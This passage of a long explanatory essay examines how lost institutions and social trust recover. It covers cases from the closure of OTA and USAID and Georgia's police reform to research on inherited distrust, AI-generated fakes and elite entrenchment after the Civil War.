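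The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that recommends improvements to government procedures, lost its funding in the same year as OTA, and Congress likewise left its founding law in force. Susan Jensen, a congressional staffer who worked on the agency's revival, describes it in *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (2015).

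Congress renewed the agency's authorisation in 2004 but gave it no money until March 2009, when it provided $1.5 million. That summer a House committee declined to recommend the larger budget that the president had requested for the next year, because the agency had no chairman, no staff and no spending. It could not start work without a chairman, and the Senate did not confirm one until March 2010. The new chairman, Paul Verkuil, was soon working from a small space borrowed from another agency, and he told Congress that restarting an agency was "no instant proposition" (*Statement of Paul R. Verkuil*, 2010).

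Obtaining the money had taken more than thirteen years, and getting a chairman into office took about thirteen months more. Several things made the revival easier than OTA's would be. The conference was cheap, and only its chairman is a full-time paid member. The rest are officials, lawyers and professors who had continued their careers while it was closed, whereas OTA relied on full-time analysts. Verkuil had done research for the old conference, and its former research director argued for its return. The Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who seldom agreed on controversial cases, both supported it, but many Republicans believed that OTA was biased.

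### A move that emptied two agencies

In 2019, two research agencies in the US Department of Agriculture lost much of their staff but kept their legal authority, budgets and records. The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies food and farming, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants. In June the department announced that most of the agencies' jobs would move from Washington to the Kansas City area. Employees had about four months to decide whether to go.

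GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) measured what happened next.

| | ERS | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time staff, September 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| Estimated departures over the next year | 121 | 157 |
| Staff in July 2020 | about 150 | about 150 |
| Staff in June 2022 | 285 | 323 |
| Staff with over two years' service, September 2018 | 84% | 82% |
| Staff with over two years' service, September 2021 | 34% | 21% |

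The agriculture secretary had predicted that both agencies would be fully staffed by early 2020, according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*. They took between two and three years to return to their 2018 size, partly because managers had left too, and too few remained to make hiring decisions. Relaxing the policy that had caused the departures also helped the agencies recover. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA hired 71 people who could work permanently from home, and officials thought this option had attracted more candidates.

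Output fell and then recovered. ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, but by 2021 it was publishing about as many research reports as before. It kept publishing its regular outlook reports throughout because the law requires them. At NIFA, the typical time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, then fell for proposals due in 2020 to less than in any of the previous five years, although NIFA officials say changes in regulations and procedures also affect the time.

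These results are encouraging, but they measure only quantity and speed. Nobody has shown whether the new economists' reports were as good as their predecessors', or whether the new grant staff were as good at spotting weak proposals. An agency can fill a post in a few months, but unless it can rehire people who left, it needs ten years to replace an employee's ten years of experience there. The share of NIFA's staff who were Black also fell, from 47% before the move to 19% two years after it.

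The department had expected to save $300 million over 15 years. An association of agricultural economists estimated instead that the move would cost $83 million to $182 million once the value of lost research was included, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The closure of USAID

The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in less than six months. President Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025. By March his administration had announced the end of about 83% of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained.

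USAID had ended about 6,780 of its 7,510 awards by March 2026, according to a GAO audit published that September and covered in Legis1's *State Department Lacks Data On Decision Process For USAID Programs* (2026). The agency's workforce fell from roughly 13,600 to 241 by April 2026, as PJ Media's *State Inherited $52 Billion in USAID Awards* (2026) reports from the same audit. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) estimates that as many as 280,000 people who worked for USAID's contractors and other partners also lost their jobs.

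Other funders rescued some of USAID's programmes. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which forecasts food crises, went offline in January 2025 and resumed publishing later that year with State Department support. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries rely on for figures on child deaths, lost their funding in February 2025. The Gates Foundation then paid to complete surveys already under way. In both cases contractors did most of the work, which meant that much of the expertise was outside USAID and a new funder could keep it together. This was possible only briefly, because contractors dismiss specialists when nobody pays for them.

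The number of deaths is harder to establish. The Associated Press's *What to know about USAID* reports that more babies and pregnant women were dying in parts of Nepal after the cuts ended nutrition and prenatal care. AP reporters also found that children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia had died after cuts to food aid. The US government has repeatedly denied that anyone died as a result of USAID's closure. The AP's reporting is good evidence against that denial, but it cannot provide a worldwide total.

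The very large totals come from statistical models rather than counts of deaths. A study in the *Lancet* compared death rates in countries that received different amounts of USAID money, and estimated that the agency's programmes had prevented 91 million deaths in the first two decades of the century. It then extended the pattern forward and projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. The projection will be too high if other donors or the countries themselves fill part of the gap. Checking it will be difficult because many of the workers who lost their jobs collected mortality data.

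By late 2026 the United States was running "an aid program without an aid agency," as Kenny and Collinson put it. USAID's legal structure still existed, and Congress continued to vote money for aid. The State Department managed about 730 of USAID's old awards but lacked complete and accurate information about them, and could not provide the staffing figures GAO requested over an 11-month period. In July the department's inspector general also found problems with staffing, training and access to computer systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026). Democrats have promised to investigate USAID's closure when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

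Even a Congress that supported a programme could not be sure that the money it approved would reach it. Congress approved $607.5 million for family planning abroad, but the administration planned to withhold or redirect about $605 million of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked State Department Budget Shows $888M Moving to US Firms* (2026).

Supporters and opponents of USAID's closure largely agree that it will be hard to reverse. Kenny and Collinson think the agency is unlikely to return in any similar form. In Head's *Long a target of conservatives, USAID has been dismantled by Team Trump* (2026), Mike Benz, who helped the administration investigate the agency, predicts a "slower ramp-up" if a later government revives it, because people will hesitate to build a career in an agency that might close again four years later. If he is right, a revived USAID would have to offer higher pay or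 stronger legal protection than the old one to attract the same people.

### How long states take to build capability

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* estimated how long a typical fragile state would need to reach a "good enough" standard of government if it improved at the pace of the twenty fastest-improving countries. It would need about 20 years for the quality of the bureaucracy, 27 for corruption and 41 for the rule of law. The quickest countries to cross those thresholds took 12, 14 and 17 years respectively. The report concluded that the fastest reformers of the twentieth century took 15 to 30 years to get from roughly Haiti's level to Ghana's.

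The method divides the gap between a country's score and the threshold by the fastest improvers' yearly gain. Suppose experts rate a country's bureaucracy at 1 on a four-point scale, the threshold is 2.5, and the fastest improvers gained 0.075 points a year. The country then needs 1.5 / 0.075 = 20 years.

Lant Pritchett and Frauke de Weijer developed this approach in a background paper for the report, *Fragile States: Stuck in a Capability Trap?* (2010). They pointed out that many fragile states were hardly improving, and that at their current pace they would need centuries to build capable institutions, or would never do so. They called this a capability trap and blamed it partly on foreign donors. A government can keep receiving aid by copying the appearance of a working institution, such as an anti-corruption commission that has a modern law but secures no convictions. Donors who expect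 quick results may also give a new agency more work than it can handle, so that it fails and its staff learn to ignore the rules.

The time estimates are much less reliable than they look. The ratings record experts' impressions, and experts may rate a country higher because its economy is growing. The ratings go back only to the 1980s or 1990s, so a figure of 41 years is a projection. Choosing the twenty fastest improvers after the fact also favours countries that were lucky or had an unusually low first rating, so most reformers should expect to take longer. However, a single agency can improve in a few years without this showing in the average for a whole government.

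The figures also describe countries that are building most of their institutions for the first time. ERS and NIFA recovered their staff numbers in under three years because the rest of the federal government could still advertise the jobs, pay the salaries and train the recruits. A country that loses one agency can expect a recovery time closer to theirs. If it loses its tax office, courts and civil service together, the World Bank's figures, which run to decades, are the better guide.

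### Georgia's new traffic police

Georgia rebuilt its traffic police much faster than those averages. Under the old system, officers bought their jobs and earned the money back by stopping drivers and demanding bribes. After the Rose Revolution of 2003 brought Mikheil Saakashvili to power, his government abolished the force, dismissing some 15,000 officers almost at once in the summer of 2004. For a few weeks there were hardly any police on the roads, and by most accounts the roads were no more dangerous than before. A much smaller patrol police then took over, with new cars, new uniforms and salaries many times higher. By 2010 more than 80% of Georgians polled had a favourable opinion of the police, which had been among the country's least trusted institutions.

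Saakashvili had won the presidency with 96% of the vote, so the dismissed officers had few allies who could reverse the decision. Foreign donors helped pay the early costs, and better tax collection later paid for the salaries. The work also suited beginners. A recruit can learn to direct traffic and respond to a call within months, and any driver can tell whether an officer has asked for a bribe. Inspecting a slaughterhouse or assessing a grant proposal takes longer to learn, and the public rarely sees the result.

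Above all, the government did not want the old routines back. Former staff are usually valuable in rebuilding because they can teach newcomers, but in Georgia they would have passed on the practice of taking bribes, so dismissing them removed an obstacle. The case is therefore a poor model for restoring an agency that used to work well.

The new force was more honest with drivers, but it was not independent of the government that had created it. In November 2007 riot police used tear gas and rubber bullets to break up opposition protests in Tbilisi.

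### When an institution should end

The Georgian traffic police deserved to be abolished, and a society that could never close an institution would have to keep many like it. An agency may also outlive its purpose. Few people want to bring back the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984.

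OTA's critics also had a reasonable case. Its reports often took too long to be useful to Congress, and other organisations could do some of the same work. Ron Packard, the congressman who led the effort to end its funding, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that its experts could work elsewhere. His argument is weaker because Congress did not move them elsewhere, and GAO did not begin its first technology assessment until about six years after OTA closed.

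Critics of USAID point to waste, high contractor overheads and projects they consider irrelevant to American interests. Head's article cites an official estimate that the United States lost between $26 billion and $29 billion to waste, fraud and abuse over two decades of rebuilding Afghanistan. However, that estimate covers all American agencies, and the Defense Department spent more of the money than USAID did. The State Department argues that its new approach is more efficient, but it will struggle to demonstrate this because its records of awards and staff are incomplete.

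How a government closes an institution matters, even when closure is the right decision. Congress gave the Civil Aeronautics Board about six years' notice and moved its remaining duties to other departments. USAID's partners learned within weeks that most of their awards were over, which left little time to work out which programmes another organisation should save.

There was also a possible compromise for OTA. In 1995 Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 jobs and reducing the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would harm the research service because the two organisations worked so differently, and the final law did not include the transfer. The transfer would have saved less than closing OTA, but a later Congress could have rebuilt the office around people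 who already knew the work.

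## How lost social trust persists across generations

A rebuilt agency can regain its reputation only if people deal with it, and a distrustful public may never do so. The same problem arises between strangers. *Generalised trust* is the expectation that most strangers will deal honestly. It differs from trust in one's own family or village, which can be strong even where hardly anyone trusts outsiders.

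### Measuring trust in strangers

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people in many countries whether most people can be trusted or whether one "can't be too careful" in dealing with them. Researchers use the share who choose the first answer to measure a country's level of trust.

Economists also use an experiment called the trust game. A player receives some money and may send it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter multiplies whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return. If the player sends €10 and it becomes €30, an honest partner might return €15 and a cheat might return nothing.

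Survey answers about trust don't always match the amount of money people send in trust games. *Social Capital as Good Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2007) reports that the survey question is a good guide to what players expect from their partners. The amount they send is a poorer guide, because some people send money out of generosity.

### The low-trust trap

Suppose a shopkeeper gains 1 when she gives credit to an honest stranger and loses 3 when she gives it to a cheat. Giving credit pays only if more than 75% of strangers are honest. In her town 90% are, so she would gain 0.6 per customer on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). But she believes the figure is 70%, which would mean an average loss of 0.2, so she refuses everyone. Because she never gives credit, she never finds out how many strangers would have repaid her, and her belief goes uncorrected.

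Excessive trust, unlike excessive distrust, tends to correct itself because it produces evidence of the mistake. If only 60% of strangers are honest and she believes that 90% are, she gives credit, loses 0.6 per customer on average, and soon notices.

Someone could get her out of the trap by making the first few deals safer. If an insurer covered a third of her losses from cheats, giving credit would pay if more than 67% of customers were honest, and she would start at once. How long she would need the insurance depends on how firmly she holds her belief. If it is as firm as one based on ten past customers, seven of them honest, about four new customers would typically raise it above 75%. If it is as firm as one based on a hundred, with the same share honest, she would need about 34.

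Guiso and colleagues add parents' teaching to this explanation. In one of their examples, people don't know whether they live in an honest society, where 80% of strangers are trustworthy, or a dishonest one, where 10% are. A trustworthy partner returns one and a half times the stake, and a cheat returns a tenth of it. An adult who will have a second chance to use what she learns trusts a stranger if she thinks there is at least a 63% chance that the society is honest. A parent teaches a child to trust strangers only if the parent thinks that chance is at least 78%, because the parent cares about the child's first deal and ignores the value of what the child would learn from it. Guiso and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that parents often bear the consequences of mistakes that children make while still at home.

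A family that starts out believing a stranger is as likely to be dishonest as honest will therefore teach its children caution. The children don't deal with strangers, so they never learn how honest people are, and they pass the same caution on, even if they live in the honest society. Raising the return from 1.5 to 1.65 doesn't change this, because it lowers the parents' threshold only to 69%. But if the return rises above 2.1, the threshold falls below 50%, and families begin to trust and discover that most people are honest. They will then go on trusting after the return falls back to 1.5.

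In the simplest version of the model, a single deal reveals how trustworthy society is. Guiso and colleagues also ran simulations in which people learn only from the partner they meet. When the return rose from 1.5 to 2 for three generations, 19% of families still permanently avoided strangers. When the rise lasted eight generations, only 2% did. A rise to just 1.6 left 36% of families permanently avoiding strangers, even when it lasted twenty generations.

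The simulations were meant to explain how medieval self-government could still affect trust in Italy. The political scientist Robert Putnam had suggested that northern Italians trust one another more than southerners do because many northern towns governed themselves in the Middle Ages. Those city-states lasted about 250 years and ended more than five centuries ago, so any effect on trust today must have survived a long period of foreign rule.

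The trap depends heavily on how rarely people deal with strangers. In the model, they get two chances in a lifetime and must stake everything they have. Guiso and colleagues concede that people would learn immediately if they could make endless tiny deals, but argue that a sensible cheat behaves well when little is at stake, and that the most important choices, such as a career or a marriage, are rare. This is a reasonable answer for large risks, but a customer who gets the right change every morning still learns something about strangers, and few people in a modern city can avoid such lessons.

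### What parents pass on

A gap in trust can also persist for a while without a trap, because children resemble their parents. If 70% of the gap passes from each generation to the next, about half remains after two generations, 24% after four (roughly a century), and less than a thousandth after 500 years. At that rate, a loss could outlast everyone who suffered it, but a gap could last from medieval times to the present only if something kept renewing it. The trap could do so, and so could politics. In a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, people who distrust one another vote for weaker law enforcement, which makes cheating easier and gives the next generation good reason for distrust.

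German survey data confirm that trusting parents tend to have trusting children, and the mother's attitude matters more than the father's. Guiso and colleagues also claim that parents teach more caution than they feel. Their evidence, a negative constant in a regression, is weak. The constant means that children of two distrustful parents are more likely than not to be distrustful, which one would expect even if parents passed on exactly what they believed.

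Data from the World Values Survey provide some further evidence for the trap. Sixty-year-olds are about 5 percentage points more likely to trust others than thirty-year-olds, and the difference is nearly twice as large in high-trust countries as in low-trust ones. This fits the idea that people in distrustful societies learn less from experience. However, the survey compares different people at one time, so the older group may have grown up in a more trusting period.

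Evidence from immigrants suggests that trust can recover when families move to a place where strangers are more trustworthy, but not within one lifetime. The trust of Americans born to immigrant parents resembles that of people in their ancestors' country, and the resemblance takes several generations to disappear.

### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, studied how the slave trade affected trust. For more than 400 years, slave traders bought people whom armies had captured and people whose neighbours had betrayed them. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. Relatives or friends had sold almost a fifth of them, and kidnappers had taken just over two-fifths. Distrust would have been sensible in such a place, and parents had good reason to teach it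 to their children.

Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey in which about 20,000 people in 17 countries said how much they trusted various groups. They estimated how many slaves traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups, relative to the size of its land, and compared people within the same country. When this measure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people in the sample), trust in neighbours was about 0.16 standard deviations lower and trust in relatives 0.13 lower. Trust in people from other ethnic groups, the closest of these measures to generalised trust, was 0.10 lower.

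These effects are small for any one person. The slave trade accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours. A small average difference could still matter to a region, because it affects millions of dealings between people.

Groups that already trusted each other less before the slave trade might have sold more people. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used a group's distance from the coast to predict how many slaves it lost, since traders shipped slaves from ports and Africans south of the Sahara had no overseas trade before then. This method gave similar results. In Africa, people whose ancestors lived further inland are more trusting, but samples from Asia and Europe show no such pattern.

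The study also separated the effect of ancestry from the effect of place by looking at people whose families had moved, since they keep their family's beliefs but live under different courts and officials. Both mattered, but ancestry mattered at least twice as much. Better courts might therefore restore part of the lost trust fairly quickly, while the larger part might have to change within families.

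This evidence does not show that the loss is permanent. The trade ended only about a century before the survey. If 24% of a gap survives for that long, an effect of 0.16 today would have started at about 0.66. Nunn and Wantchekon accept that they cannot tell from their data whether the low trust is a trap or the result of a shock that is still fading.

### Informers in East Germany

East Germany lasted only about forty years. Its secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s, these informers made up around 1% of the population.

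*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district boundary. The districts had no power to make laws, but each had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited far more informers than others. To rule out purely local reasons for heavy spying, the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

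Trust in strangers after reunification was about 0.10 standard deviations lower where the density of Stasi informers had been one standard deviation higher. People there were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and workers earned about €84 less a month. Records from the 1920s and 1930s show no matching differences in turnout, unemployment or self-employment, so the gaps probably did not exist before the Stasi.

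The result depends on the method. In the raw data, counties with more informers had slightly more trust, perhaps because the Stasi sent more informers to places with a lively civic life. The raw comparison mixes the effect of spying with the Stasi's reasons for spying, and the boundary design is meant to separate them.

Lichter and colleagues found smaller effects among people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under surveillance. The effects on political interest and engagement also shrank somewhat in the 2000s. Both findings suggest that the loss fades from one generation to the next, but very few people born after 1989 had answered the questions on trust.

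### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

People can lose trust in a particular service within months. In 2011 the CIA was looking for proof that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. *The Guardian* revealed the scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban then told parents that health workers were spies and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

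*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared children born before and after the news in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, whose voters were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates in districts with high support (the 90th percentile) fell by 23 to 39% relative to districts with low support (the 10th). Polio cases also rose. An increase of one standard deviation in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more cases per district, about the average district's total.

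Health workers held about as many vaccination drives in the hostile districts as elsewhere, but parents there had changed their behaviour. They took sick children to formal doctors less often, and vaccination fell further among girls than boys, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cannot say how much damage the CIA would have done without the Taliban's propaganda, because the propaganda drew on what the CIA had done.

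The loss was not permanent. Pakistan recorded 306 polio cases in 2014 and only 8 in 2017, after a large campaign sent vaccinators door to door with armed protection. The campaign resembles the insurance in the shopkeeper's example because it kept up contact with families who would not have gone to a clinic. But confidence remained fragile. In April 2019 a false rumour that the vaccine had made schoolchildren ill in Peshawar set off mass refusals, and the country had 147 cases that year.

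### Could the results be noise?

Studies that trace present attitudes to events long ago have a statistical weakness, because neighboring places resemble each other in many ways. If trust and rainfall both change gradually from one end of a map of 200 villages to the other but have no connection, the wetter half will still be the more trusting half about half the time. A standard test would treat that match as 200 pieces of evidence, although it is closer to two.

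In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly tested how serious this problem is by creating pairs of unrelated variables that vary smoothly across a map. Even with modest similarity between neighbouring places, standard methods reported strong relationships far too often, and the calculated odds of a chance result were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Kelly (2021) then took twenty published studies of historical persistence and replaced the proposed historical cause in each with artificial noise that had the same spatial pattern. Few of the proposed causes did substantially better than the noise.

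Nunn and Wantchekon had tried to deal with this problem by recalculating their margins of error with a method that Timothy Conley published in 1999, and the margins hardly changed. But they treated places more than five degrees apart, roughly 550 kilometres, as unrelated, and the resemblance between African regions may well extend further. Kelly also reports that the available corrections vary too widely to be of much use. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2025) argue that much of this research has probably not controlled adequately for spurious correlation, and they propose a new regression procedure and two diagnostic tests.

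Of the three studies, the one on the slave trade is most vulnerable to this criticism, because both the cause and the outcome follow broad regional patterns. The comparison with Asia and Europe helps answer it a little, but adds only two cases. The evidence on ancestry helps more, because it comes partly from people who no longer live where their ancestors did.

The German study compares neighbouring counties, which removes most broad regional trends, but it has few independent cases because only 14 districts set the level of spying. Lichter and colleagues checked their results by randomly reshuffling the outcomes 2,999 times. The effect on trust held up, while the effect on self-employment became doubtful. Reshuffling destroys any spatial pattern, so this test is easier to pass than Kelly's.

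The Pakistani study is the least vulnerable to confounding by lasting differences between regions, because it measures changes within the same districts over a few years. That short period also means it provides the least evidence on whether lost trust persists across generations. The evidence that trust can fall quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stays low for centuries.

### Where trust came back

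Eastern Germany is the obvious place to look for recovery because its institutions changed almost overnight in 1990. In 2007, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans did, but that the two groups were slowly converging. They estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear, after 45 years of division. Their study concerns views on what the state should do, although people often cite it as evidence about trust.

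Helmut Rainer and Thomas Siedler's *Does Democracy Foster Trust?* (2009) found that East Germans were less trusting than West Germans soon after reunification and had become no more trusting after over a decade of democracy. The paper attributes this largely to the unemployment and other economic setbacks that many East Germans suffered in the 1990s. If so, people were responding to new bad experiences as well as inherited ones, and the fact that distrust persisted does not by itself show that it was self-perpetuating.

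Social trust did recover in West Germany. In the early 1950s, only about one West German in eight told pollsters that most people could be trusted. By the early 1990s, more than a third did. The country had emerged from a dictatorship that encouraged people to denounce their neighbours, and it then had decades of growth and reliable courts. Guiso and colleagues' model requires such a long improvement in the rewards of dealing with strangers for a society to escape low trust. Some of the rise may have another cause, since people who had recently lived under the Nazis may also have been wary of the pollsters.

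In Denmark, the share of people who trust most others rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009. *Danish Exceptionalism* (Sønderskov and Dinesen, 2014) credits rising education, the replacement of older generations and, in particular, better state institutions. The rise was far too fast for a process in which 70% of any gap passes from parent to child, so many adults must have changed their minds. Denmark's experience shows that trust can rise quickly. But nearly half of Danes already trusted most people in 1979, so it is less informative about how a society gets out of deep distrust.

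### AI-generated fakes and trust in evidence

Cheap AI-generated pictures and videos could damage trust by leading people to believe fakes or to stop believing genuine evidence. The second effect resembles the low-trust trap, because someone who dismisses all footage can't learn from it that most footage is real.

Some evidence suggests that fakes influence even people who have been told about them. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), participants watched a fabricated video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Many still treated the person as guilty after a warning that the video was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. But video may not be unusually deceptive. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025) showed Americans invented political scandals and found that fake video was no more convincing than the same story in text or audio.

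Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can escape a true scandal by calling it fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the false denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video. It did not lower their general trust in the media. These null results may already be dated, because the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, when people had better reason to assume that a video was genuine.

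National surveys have not shown a collapse either. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. That average could hide falling trust among people who see many fakes, and the survey cannot show what trust would have been without the fakes.

Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2025) asked readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, which most people find hard. Afterwards the readers trusted news less, including news from the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the following days, and five months later they were slightly more likely than other readers to have kept their subscriptions. This is probably because a source known for checking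 its pictures becomes more valuable when people doubt pictures in general.

Lower trust therefore did not lead these readers to withdraw, whereas it leads the shopkeeper to refuse credit. The readers already had a newspaper whose record they knew. The experiment did not include people who had given up on newspapers before it began, and those people are more likely to be in the shopkeeper's position.

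## Entrenched actors who block recovery

Some losses leave behind people who would be worse off if anyone repaired the damage, unlike the shopkeeper who refuses credit, who would be glad to learn that her customers are honest. When a government closes its food inspectorate, careless slaughterhouses save the cost of cleaning, and they can give some of that money to politicians who promise to keep the inspectors away. *Entrenchment* means using a position one has gained to make that position harder to remove. A mild example is the wartime agencies whose staff and clients defended them after the emergency.

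### How an elite can cancel a reform

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish formal power, such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from money, weapons or organisation. In their model, a few landowners and many workers compete in every period. The stronger side decides whether landowners pay competitive wages or use coercion to pay less. It also decides whether the next period will be democratic. The strength of each side is:

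landowners: φMθ

workers: ω + η

M is the number of landowners, θ is what each spends on bribes, lobbying or hired thugs, and φ is how much strength each unit of spending buys. The workers' ability to organise, ω, varies unpredictably. Democracy gives them an extra advantage, η, which is zero when they cannot vote.

Suppose 100 landowners employ 10,000 workers, each of whom can produce 1 unit of output. Coercion wastes a tenth of the output, and the landowners take 40% of the rest. Each landowner then gains 36 units from coercion, and each worker loses 0.46. The workers lose 4,600 units in total, more than the 3,600 the landowners gain, but no single worker has much reason to pay for a campaign, and in the model none does.

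If φ is 1 and each landowner spends 0.20 when workers have no vote, the landowners' combined strength is 20, which wins, say, four contests out of five. A reform then gives workers the vote, which adds 5 to the workers' strength. If each landowner now spends 0.25, the landowners' combined strength rises to 25 and they again win four out of five. They choose this amount because each of them spends until a little more would not raise the chance of winning enough to justify the cost. That point depends on the margin between the two sides, so when the vote reduces the margin, the landowners spend more to restore it. The extra spending per landowner is η/(φM), which here is 0.05.

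When landowners fully offset the reform, workers gain the vote but their wages are no more likely to rise. Landowners can do this only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as it did before and each further unit of influence costs the same as the last. Otherwise, they offset only part of the reform.

Giving workers a somewhat stronger vote can even hurt them, because it makes democracy more expensive for landowners and gives them more reason to fight it. But if the vote is strong enough, a landowner who spends a little while the others spend nothing cannot change the result, so nobody starts spending and democracy becomes permanent. The old pattern may remain possible under the same rules, because each landowner could still gain by spending if all the others did. Which outcome occurs can then depend on what landowners expect one another to do.

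In a second version of the model, abolishing elections takes more strength than setting wages. Elections may then survive for a long time while economic policy continues to favor the landowners, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

### Slaveholding families after the Civil War

The American South is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example. Enslaved people made up about half of Southern wealth in 1860, as slaveholders counted it. Emancipation ended all of that property, and slaveholders received compensation only in Washington, D.C. By 1870 the wealth of white Southern households at the 90th percentile had fallen by 75%. Black men gained the vote, and around 2,000 held public office in the years that followed.

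Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used census records to follow white families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. In a 2019 version of the study, they found that families with 18 or more slaves held about 20% less wealth in 1870 than families that had been just as rich in 1860 but had owned only one. Yet the sons of the larger slaveholders had almost caught up by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the figures for sons are estimates based on their occupations and where they lived.

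The slaveholding families kept their land because proposals to confiscate it failed. They also kept their connections. Their sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own, and these ties helped some of them move into textiles and trade.

This shows that the old elite still had resources to invest in politics, but it is weaker evidence that politics restored their wealth. The comparison families were also rich white Southerners who benefited from laws that kept Black workers' wages low. Those laws could have made both groups much richer without changing the gap between them.

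More direct evidence on politics comes from Texas. *The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) uses the 1860 census to identify state legislators who had owned slaves or whose fathers' families had. During the Civil War, nearly all legislators came from slave-owning families. The share fell sharply when Congress put the South under military supervision, though never below 30%, then rebounded to more than half and was still around 50% in 1900. These legislators were more likely than others in the same party to oppose schooling and voting rights for Black Texans and to support a poll tax.

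In Texas, Republicans won the legislature in the first election under the new constitution and created a state police force and a board of education. Democrats won back the legislature in 1872, abolished the state police and redrew the electoral districts to make it harder for Black candidates to win. By the 1873 election, neither the army nor the state police was there to protect voters, and Black turnout fell. The next legislature strengthened landlords' rights over tenants and their crops. A poll tax followed in 1902 and kept most Black people and many poor white people from voting for decades.

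The landowners not only offset the vote but eventually took it away from most of the people who had gained it. The federal government, which the Southern elite could not outspend, finally restored it. After federal officials began registering voters under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the share of eligible Black residents on Mississippi's rolls rose from about 7% to nearly 60% within three years. The workers' loss had lasted for most of a century, even though the constitutional amendment that guaranteed their vote was in force throughout.

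### Rulers who become harder to remove

An entrenched group can also lose power to one of its own members. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups by insiders, and only about a tenth to popular uprisings. The main danger to a new dictator therefore comes from the generals and ministers who helped him take power. They can threaten to overthrow him if he takes more than his agreed share, but a coup is risky, and they cannot easily see what he is doing.

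Suppose the allies lose 10 if they tolerate a power grab, nothing if they remove the ruler, and 30 if they try and fail. They should act only if their chance of success is above two in three. That chance starts at 80%. The ruler replaces a regimental commander, which lowers the chance to 70%, and the allies do not notice in time. He then takes over the secret police, which lowers the chance to 60%. From then on, the allies will not resist even when they can see what he is doing. Svolik calls a ruler in this position an established autocrat.

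He found that the risk of a coup does fall the longer a leader has been in office. Some of that decline may be due to selection. If half of all dictators were weak and faced a 20% risk of removal every year, while the other half were strong and faced a 5% risk, the average risk would start at 12.5%. After ten years most of the weak ones would be gone, and the average risk for the survivors would be about 7%, although no individual would have become any safer. Histories of particular regimes are better evidence for Svolik's mechanism, because they can show a ruler taking over one command after another.

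Even an established autocrat grows old and dies, which gives his allies a new chance to bargain. He also depends on soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, at least until machines can replace them.

### How often democracies recover

Many countries return to democracy after losing it, so entrenchment does not always work. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries and counts a decline once a country's score has dropped by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, used these ratings to identify declines that were closely followed by, and linked to, a recovery. The version published in 2025 counts 102 of these "U-turns" among 198 periods of decline since 1900, or 52%. For the last thirty years, the rate is 73%. Nine in ten U-turns restored or improved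 on the earlier level of democracy.

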